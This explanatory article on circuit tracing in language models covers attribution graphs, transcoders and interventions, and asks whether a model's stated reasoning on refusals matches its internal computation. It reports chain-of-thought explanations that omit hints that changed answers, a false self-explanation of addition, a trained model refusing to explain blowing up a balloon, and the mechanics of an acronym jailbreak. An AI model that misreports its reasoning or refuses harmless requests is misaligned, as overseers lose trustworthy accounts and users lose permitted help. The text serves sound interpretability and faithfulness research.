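# Circuit-level case studies comparing a language model's computation with its stated reasoning on harmful requests

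## Background: stated reasoning, internal computation and refusal

A circuit-level case study traces the internal steps that lead a language model to one particular word of its response to a single prompt. Researchers can check whether this trace agrees with the model's stated reasoning, meaning whatever the model writes about why or how it answers. This is useful in safety work because when a model refuses a dangerous request and gives the danger as its reason, developers want to know whether the danger triggered the refusal or a single alarming word did.

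The best-known studies come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces parts of the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, on tasks ranging from adding two numbers to refusing harmful requests.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a response of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. Models learn to predict the next token by training on very large amounts of text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that we can infer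 little about how a model predicts tokens from knowing that it was trained to do so.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks many layers of the same two components. For each token position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

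$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives from the layer below. (They leave out a rescaling step.) The final vector therefore equals the initial token vector plus everything the components have added along the way. That sum is what makes it sensible to ask how much one component contributed to one output word, although each contribution still depends on the ones before it.

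The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately, using a large collection of artificial neurons. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from every position it can draw on, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine which earlier tokens supply information to the current position. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as running vertically through the layers and attention as running horizontally across the text. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary entry and then turns the scores into probabilities (*VISIT*, 2023).

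A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Anyone who runs the model can record them, but they are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned, sparsely active units that often match a concept a person can name. Beckmann and Queloz describe one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the feature affects the output and is not merely correlated with the topic.

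In this design, a token can influence only what comes after it. A model can also go through several steps of reasoning within a single run, before writing anything about them, and Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku routinely does this.

### How safety training produces refusals

A model trained only to continue text does not reliably refuse dangerous requests, and training it only to be helpful can make it more compliant, so developers add safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights until it produces similar text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the responses that human raters prefer. Both methods target the model's output, so they teach it to refuse certain kinds of requests without specifying which properties of a request should trigger the refusal.

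What triggers a model's refusal can differ greatly from the reason it states. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split a typical training refusal into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains the harm. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the refusals. After training on both statements and rationales, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, saying it could not help with anything potentially harmful. After training on rationales alone, it gave instructions. On XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless questions that look harmful, the model trained on both answered 39%, and the model trained on rationales alone answered 71%. Both complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test set, but on another, the rationale-only model's compliance rose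 from 2% to 6%.

Kim and Kim conclude that training on stock refusals makes a model rely on surface cues. Their models are small and were trained on a few hundred safety examples, which is very different from how companies train commercial models. Still, the balloon refusal is a clear example of a fluent reason that does not fit the request.

Safety training also fails when a model complies with a request it would ordinarily refuse. A prompt that causes this is called a jailbreak. Lindsey and colleagues note that jailbreaks are diverse, often specific to one model, and likely to work by different mechanisms, so an explanation of one may not apply to another.

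### Where stated reasoning appears, and when it is faithful

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. It can affect that answer because the model can attend to the intermediate results it has written down when generating later tokens. It can also make no difference to the answer.

Refusals often include a reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used another model to classify the reasons in the responses that did not comply. They first checked this judge against 100 responses that two of the researchers had coded by hand. About 70% of the refusals appealed to ethics or law, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules and 1% claimed inability. These rates varied widely by model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason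 in 92% of its refusals.

These figures describe the wording of responses, and Li and colleagues did not look inside the models. They scored compliance by what each response delivered, because models often announce a refusal and then help, or agree to help and then do not. When a refusal opens with a stock phrase and gives its reason afterwards, the written reason cannot have caused the opening words, although an internal representation of the same danger might have.

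A self-explanation is the account a model gives when someone asks, after it has answered, how or why it produced that answer. Lindsey and colleagues observe that a model learns to explain itself by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns the task itself through a different process. The model's method and its ability to explain that method can therefore develop separately.

Stated reasoning is faithful when it correctly reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, take the idea from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who defined faithfulness as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. A chain of thought is faithful if the answer depended on the steps as written. A reason given in a refusal is faithful if the property it names, such as the toxicity of a mixture,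 caused the refusal. A self-explanation is faithful if it describes the method the model used, rather than another method that would have given the same result. A stated reason can be true but unfaithful, as when a refusal correctly says that a request is illegal but the model reacted to a keyword.

A model's account of its reasoning can fall short by leaving something out or by asserting something that did not happen. Some omission is unavoidable because a few sentences cannot record a computation spread over many layers and positions. Zaman and Srivastava call this incompleteness and distinguish it from unfaithfulness. Usage in the field is looser. *Thought Branches* (2025), for instance, applies "unfaithful" to chains of thought that omit causally relevant information. An omission can mislead as badly as a false claim if the missing factor determined the answer, but the two need different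 evidence. Researchers can establish an omission by showing that an unmentioned factor influenced the answer, whereas to establish a false claim they have to show that a reported step did not take place, which is much easier if they know which steps did.

### What behavioural tests can show

Most evidence on faithfulness comes from tests that don't examine the model's internal computation. In the standard test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C differs from the model's first answer. The researcher counts only the cases in which the model switches to C, and scores the chain of thought as faithful only if it mentions the hint.

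Anthropic ran this test on two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava found even lower rates in three smaller models, which were unfaithful by this measure in at least 80% of cases. The kind of hint also affects how often a model acknowledges it. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

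Researchers disagree about how much of this silence is mere incompleteness. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought for the same question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model's rate reached nearly 90% within 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or black squares marked the answer. Even the high figure offers limited reassurance, because a user normally reads only one chain of thought. A simple shortage of space also does not easily explain Anthropic's result, since its unfaithful chains of thought were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones.

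Zaman and Srivastava make a better argument with a second test, which replaces the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis. In many settings, this changed the answer for more than 20% of the chains that had failed the hint test. A chain of thought can evidently omit the hint and still contribute to the answer.

Suppose a hint changes the model's answer from B to C and the chain of thought never mentions it. The hint was the only change to the prompt, so it influenced the answer, and the stated reasoning is incomplete. The test can't show whether the model copied C outright, gave the arguments for C a little extra weight at each step, or worked backward from C to find supporting premises, since all three could produce the same answer without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* proposes narrowing the possibilities by restarting the model from different points in its chain of thought to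 see which sentences carry the hint's influence. This locates the influence in the text but doesn't reveal the computation behind any single token.

Barez and colleagues stress that two models may produce the same outputs from the same inputs in radically different ways. For example, one model might add 36 and 59 by carrying the one, and another by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. Both answer 95, so a researcher who sees only correct sums cannot tell which model describes its method truthfully. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews a series of behavioural studies of chains of thought and notes that none examines internal representations. Researchers who study circuits try to fill that gap with attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing which features influenced other features and the output.

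### The four main cases

Four of the cases that Lindsey and colleagues published bear directly on the comparison between computation and stated reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Case | What the user asks | Account of reasoning in the response | Harmful request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of 36 and 59, then how the model got it | Self-explanation | No |
| Hinted cosine | A calculation the model cannot do directly, with an answer suggested by the user | Chain of thought | No |
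| Plain refusal | Something dangerous, asked openly | None elicited | Yes |
| Acronym jailbreak | Something dangerous, with the key word hidden in the initials of a phrase | None elicited | Yes |

None of these cases compares a model's stated reasoning with its computation on a harmful request. In the addition and cosine cases, the researchers check the model's account of its method against the attribution graph and find that the account is false, but the requests are harmless. In the refusal and jailbreak cases, the request is harmful, but the model writes no chain of thought and nobody asks it to explain itself afterwards.

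The jailbreak response does give a reason for refusing, ending with a brief remark that giving details would be unethical and potentially illegal. Lindsey and colleagues did not test that remark against the model's computation. They traced how each refusal begins, with the word "However" in the jailbreak and the opening "I" in the plain refusal. Their harmful-request cases are therefore evidence about what triggers or delays a refusal, and they contain no finding that the model misreported its reason for refusing.

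In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the description of attribution graphs and found groups of features responsible for a harmful-advice jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens of written reasoning.

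## Building and testing an attribution graph

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data. The answer alone doesn't show which. Lindsey and colleagues use this prompt to introduce their method. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), gives the full procedure and also applies it to a small 18-layer research model.

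Researchers first build a more readable approximation of the model and use it to trace what led to one output token. This gives them a hypothesis about the original model. They then alter the original model's internal activity and check whether it responds as the hypothesis predicts.

### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Since single neurons are so hard to interpret, researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network whose features stand in for the neurons in the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of all later layers. The activations of the features at layer $\ell$ are

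$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell),$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at that layer and each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell$ is the direction to which one feature responds. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, which leaves most features inactive on any given token. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features at that layer and all earlier ones write there:

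$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training adjusts the two sets of weights to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

The first term is the gap between the estimate and the real MLP output $y^\ell$. The second is a penalty on each active feature. Since tanh levels off, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, which favors solutions with few active features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token, because graphs of that density had proved readable.

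The transcoders trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku have up to 30 million features across all layers. The largest training run used about 16 billion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuning data, the latter being relevant to the study of refusals. On average, 235 features are active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. The 18-layer model was easier to approximate. With 10 million features, its error was about 11.5%, and 88 features were active per token.

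A per-layer transcoder is simpler than a cross-layer transcoder, and its features write only to the layer where they read. When a model carries the same concept through many layers, a per-layer graph shows a separate feature for it at each one. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into features at layer 1, and the average path from prompt to answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

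The shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph misdescribes it. Cross-layer transcoders also need many more output weights for the same number of features, although Ameisen and colleagues found that they matched or beat per-layer ones with equal training compute. They estimate that training 2 million cross-layer features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and that 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours.

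Researchers who only want to know what fine-tuning changed can train a smaller set of features. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) kept the base model's MLPs and trained features to supply only the difference between the base model and a version fine-tuned for reasoning. They needed ten or fewer features per layer and token. They traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features, and removing those features cut response length by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Safety training is also fine-tuning, so the same approach might isolate the features it adds, but Hu and colleagues did not study refusals.

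### Fitting the replacement model to one prompt

The replacement model uses the transcoder's estimates in place of all the MLP outputs. On its own, it is a rough copy of the original: with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was demanding because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, errors in early layers feed into later ones, and tracing a model that often gives a different answer would be of little use for understanding the original.

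Researchers correct for the transcoder's errors separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its activity and compute the difference $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ at every layer and token position. Each difference enters the graph as an error node, a fixed quantity that makes up for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also hold the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise the residual stream, at their recorded values. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model.

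On that prompt, the local replacement model's output is identical to the original's. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing would pass the same check, because the error nodes would make up the whole difference. The more important measure is how much of the influence on the answer passes through features. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there.

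Besides its attention pattern, each attention head has output weights that determine what information it copies. Holding the pattern fixed makes the copying linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, which the graph's arithmetic requires. The drawback is that the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the token it came from.

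Ameisen and colleagues give a simple case in which the omission makes the explanation inadequate. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Simple models make this prediction with attention heads that attend to the token after the previous "Aunt". The attribution graph has direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it does not show the match on "Aunt" that explains them. The omission matters less for the Dallas prompt because the interesting step, from a city to its state, takes place among the features.

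An alternative is to model attention as well. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, supports graphs from what the research group OpenMOSS calls Complete Replacement Models. These graphs add interpretable attention nodes to the usual features and show what caused a node to attend where it did. Neuronpedia offers them for Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model than the commercial ones, and has published a version of the Dallas graph.

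### Choosing a token and computing the edges

An attribution graph explains one output token, so the researcher has to choose which token to study. The choice is obvious for a one-word answer such as "Austin". In a refusal, the first word is often the most informative because that is where the response departs from compliance. But a graph for that word provides no evidence about how the model produced the reason stated two sentences later, which would need separate graphs.

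Tracing a late token can also show that the model began preparing for it earlier. Lindsey and colleagues had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and traced the final word of the second line, "rabbit". Important features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

Once the token is fixed, the graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. A feature that is active at two positions in the prompt counts as two nodes. Each edge carries a number, the direct contribution of a source node $s$ to a target node $t$. For a source feature with activation $a_s$,

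$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad u_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t},$$

where $u_t$ is the total input to the target before the JumpReLU threshold. The weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{s,\ell \to t}\; v_t .$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that the source feature writes at layer $\ell$, and $v_t$ is the direction the target feature responds to. The matrix $J$ maps the source's vector to the point where the target reads its input. It sums over every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads that avoids the MLPs, because the features already replace the MLPs. The weight therefore measures how well the source's vector, after $J$ is applied, aligns with the direction the target detects. The weight depends on the attention patterns, so it is fixed for a given prompt but can differ between prompts.

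The following numbers are invented. Suppose a prompt describes a character in a novel who suddenly has chest pain. The target is a "medical emergency" feature with a threshold of 1.0. Two features support the target and one opposes it.

| Source feature (invented) | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 4.0 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| Sudden onset | 3.0 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
| Fiction | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
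| Total input | | | 2.0 |

The total of 2.0 exceeds the threshold, so the "medical emergency" feature is active. Without the "fiction" feature, the total would be 3.2. Without "chest pain", the total would be zero and the "medical emergency" feature would be inactive, even though "sudden onset" still adds to the total. If the "medical emergency" feature had a weight of 1.5 to the output word "doctor", it would add 3.0 to that word's score.

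In a real graph, this sum also includes the contributions of tokens and error nodes, and it is exact for the recorded prompt. It gives only a prediction of what would happen if someone changed an activation, because it leaves out two possible effects in the original model: the change might shift attention patterns or activate a feature that was previously off.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, most of them negligible. To decide which to keep, researchers estimate how much each node influences the output through all direct and indirect paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to one. In the invented example, the absolute contributions add up to 4.4, so "chest pain" accounts for 45% of the target's input, and "sudden onset" and "fiction" for 27% each. If the target supplied half of the input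 to "doctor", then "chest pain" would account for 0.45 × 0.5, or about 23%, of that input through the target.

With the rescaled edges in a matrix $\bar{A}$, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I .$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. Because the calculation ignores signs, a strongly opposing feature ranks as high as an equally strong supporting one and survives pruning. A researcher has to check the sign of the original edge to tell them apart.

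By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the graph manageable without losing important paths. They compared several settings on one acronym-completion prompt for the 18-layer model. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph accounts for, counting both error nodes and pruned nodes as unexplained.

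| Node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study a 55-node graph in an afternoon, but the graph is missing about 30% of the relevant input. If the model's stated reasoning includes a consideration that the graph lacks, the model may still have used it. The consideration could be in the part that was cut or in an error node.

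### Labelling features and grouping them

After training, each feature is identified only by a number. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is strongly active and checking which output tokens it promotes. Features in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to a particular word. Many features in late layers promote a particular word and are given labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so researchers may also have to look at their neighbours in the graph.

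Researchers can mislabel features even in simple domains. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in their examples. The feature actually responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They corrected the error by checking the feature on every two-digit addition problem. No check this complete exists for features related to harm, and they warn that labels like "harmful request" may lump together features with different roles.

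The next step is to merge features with related meanings into supernodes. On an acronym prompt containing the word "Digital", three features responded to that word in different cases and contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym and all three had positive edges to the same later nodes. Grouping is often unavoidable because features tend to be narrower than the concepts people care about. For example, Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them.

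In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues grouped features into supernodes that include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". One path runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". This is the two-step reasoning that the prompt seems to call for. They also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside it, so an account that described only the two steps would apparently be correct but incomplete.

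Grouping nodes involves judgement, so a researcher who expects two-step reasoning could group them in a way that shows it. Lindsey and colleagues limit this risk by fixing their labels and groups before they measure the effects of any intervention.

Manual work is also slow, and Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite a figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. Their method generates four or five short prompts related to the original, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and records where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then assign the feature a role and a name. A feature that is consistently strongest on "Texas" goes in the "Texas" group, and one that peaks on the "is" just before "Austin" goes in the "say Austin" group.

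Birardi and Paulo tested the automatic grouping rules on the Dallas prompt with Gemma-2-2B. The rules placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight supernodes. A published human annotation of the same prompt used 21 features in five supernodes. To compare the two groupings, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to change the model's answer to Austin by suppressing the original state's features and amplifying those from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. It never worked with random sets of features matched for number and layer.

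This is good evidence that automatic labels can match human ones on a simple factual question, though the comparison used only one human-labelled graph. In tests that swapped the prompts' entities within each domain, the automatic groups produced the intended answer for 73% of pairs of states and 78% of pairs of literary characters, but only 19% of pairs of paintings. All the test questions concerned facts whose intermediate steps have obvious one-word names. It is unknown whether the rules would work on a refusal, where the decisive concept might be "a user asking for something dangerous".

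A language model can also do the labelling and grouping. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a pipeline for this, tested on one model and 15 reference graphs. It groups features without using their layer, their position in the prompt or the edges between them, all of which human readers rely on. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. No automatic grouping method they tried could produce every grouping they needed. Yang, Xiong and colleagues also left annotation to human experts in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that processes images.

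### Intervening on the original model

A finished graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers still have to test whether the original model works the same way. In an intervention, they weaken, remove or strengthen chosen features in the original model and record what changes.

In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each supernode in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unaffected. The two paths were therefore as separate as the graph had indicated. The model's answers also changed sensibly. It named other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed, and continued with something other than a capital when "say a capital" was suppressed.

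A more specific test is to change the intermediate step and predict the new answer. The researchers first traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find a group of California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a model relying entirely on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name the capital of California.

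Birardi and Paulo's control experiments show why a swap is better evidence than suppression. In three of their four subject areas, random sets of features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but rarely produced the intended new answer. Many kinds of damage can make a model less likely to say "Austin", but getting it to say "Sacramento" requires changing something it uses to represent the state.

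#### Constrained patching

Intervening on a cross-layer feature is harder because the feature writes to several layers. Adding its altered output at every layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice. If activity at layer 2 causes part of the activity at layer 3, a change at layer 2 will already alter layer 3, and adding the feature's own layer-3 change on top exaggerates the result.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. To alter a layer-1 feature over layers 1 to 5, for example, they take the MLP outputs recorded at those five layers and change only that feature's contribution. They hold the outputs at these values and let the model compute the later layers normally. The MLPs within the range can't respond to the change, so the feature's effect is counted only once. The experiment tests how the later layers respond.

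Some successful predictions are therefore not evidence that the graph describes the original model. Suppose the graph has a chain from feature A to feature B, then to feature C and an output word. If B reads from a layer within the patched range, suppressing A has to change B by the amount on the edge, as Ameisen and colleagues note, because the intervention uses the same weights and attention patterns as the graph. Changes in C and the output word do test the graph, because they depend on how the original model responds. Those predictions can fail because the chain exists only in the replacement model, or because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm it.

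This is why Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important validation. Output is easy to interpret, and the constraint does not guarantee the result. The test also does not depend on labelling the later features correctly, because anyone can see whether the model wrote "Sacramento", whatever the "say a capital" features represent.

The position of an intervention can also help test the graph. For the rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature at one position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break, where the planning appeared in the graph.

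#### How strong the evidence is

Researchers choose how strong an intervention is and which layers it covers. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little to notice, so they commonly set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym study, suppressing the group that promotes an A in the second position had only a minor effect at −1 times its activation, but a clear one at −5. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that interventions this strong are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. They also typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. Their interventions are therefore much better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size, and a graph can't support a claim such as "this feature accounts for 40% of the refusal".

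They also ran a broader check that did not depend on hand-picked examples. For 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence predicted by the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This agreement is useful but has many exceptions, and it weakens as the distance between layers grows.

Attention patterns also stayed fixed during the intervention in these experiments, so the results leave out any effect a feature has by redirecting attention. Birardi and Paulo let attention change in response to the intervention, which makes their successful swaps somewhat stronger evidence about how the model normally behaves. Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the model with its MLPs replaced, so their results show that the replacement model responds as expected, but not whether the original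 would.

### Open-source tools

Anyone can now apply the method to models with public weights by using an open-source library. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote the library, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, May 2025). The library computes graphs, displays them for annotation and runs interventions, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters (*Circuit-Tracer*, 2025).

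The *circuit-tracer* library needs a trained transcoder for each model. Its documentation lists cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and per-layer ones for the Qwen-3 models and for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The library's default pruning thresholds are the same 80% and 98% that Ameisen and colleagues use. By default, it traces back from the most likely next tokens, taking as many as needed to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. Users can instead specify the tokens, which would be useful for comparing the first word of a refusal with the first word of an answer.

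Computing a graph takes little time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the library to study planning in the Qwen-3 family, reports that it takes a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. The paper traces only the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. Reading a graph takes far longer, which is why researchers are interested in automatic labels.

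On Neuronpedia, users can generate graphs in a browser without writing code. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that they can also run interventions there, such as suppressing a group of features, and read the altered output. An earlier update, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), introduced an automatic labelling method that uses the tokens a feature promotes, which makes it better at recognising "say Austin" features.

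If a model has no ready-made transcoder, researchers can train a cross-layer one with the *CLT-Forge* library (2026). All of these tools require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't use them to repeat the Claude 3.5 Haiku experiments and have to look for similar mechanisms in open models. Even with a ready-made transcoder, the graph may not be readable. Lindsey and colleagues, using their own tools and model, gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

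## Deciding what counts as a mismatch: the addition example

Once researchers have a readable graph, they still have to compare it with the model's explanation. Someone who reads the graph first can usually find one feature that fits the explanation and another that the explanation leaves out, and could defend calling the result either a match or a mismatch. It is safer to decide what the explanation claims, and what would count against it, before reading the graph.

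In *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of self-explanations, Eftekharizadeh (2026) fixed every measure, control and decision rule before reading the data that would settle the question. Without this precaution, a researcher can keep trying measures and layers until one gives a result they like.

### From a sentence to a testable claim

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Quote the statement exactly and identify the output token whose origin it describes.
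2. Divide it into claims about intermediate steps, small enough that one could be true and the next false.
3. For each claim, write down which features and connections the graph should contain if the claim is true, and how the answer should change when someone alters them.
4. Write down what would contradict the claim. A missing feature is not enough, because every graph is incomplete. The evidence has to show that something else does the job the claim gives to the missing step.

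Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When asked to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and "then added the tens (3+5+1=9)". The reply describes how the model arrived at "95", so "95" is the token to trace.

The model could have reached 95 in other ways, and evidence that it used one of them would contradict this account. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, mentions the possibility that the model memorised a huge table of sums. It could also estimate the total and correct the last digit.

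| Claim in the explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It added 6 and 9 | A feature that responds to these two last digits and promotes a sum ending in 5 | A last digit that comes from a memorised answer to the whole problem |
| It carried the 1 | A feature that is active whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and that influences the tens digit | A tens digit that stays the same when an intervention removes the carry |
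| It added 3, 5 and 1 | Features for the two tens digits that combine with the carry to give 9 | A tens digit that comes from an estimate of the whole sum |

A carry feature would be easy to recognise. The researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted it on a square, with one number along each axis. A feature for the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one for a particular pair of last digits as a regular grid of points. A carry feature would be active for 6+9 and 7+8 but not for 1+4, so it would appear as the same triangle in every ten-by-ten block.

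Lindsey and colleagues did not decide in advance how they would compare the model's explanation with its computation. They already knew the model's method from an earlier graph and asked for the explanation out of curiosity. This matters little here because column addition has definite steps that are hard to reinterpret to fit the graph. A refusal that gives "this could hurt people" as its reason is much easier to reinterpret.

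Some explanations can be tested without a graph. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog use yes-or-no claims about whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, and check each claim by making the edit. This works for claims about which part of a prompt mattered, but it does little to show whether a model added by carrying or by estimating, since both give correct sums.

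### What the graph for "95" contains

In the attribution graph, two main paths lead to the answer. One estimates the size of the sum: features for numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other determines the last digit: features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup table" feature for that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5.

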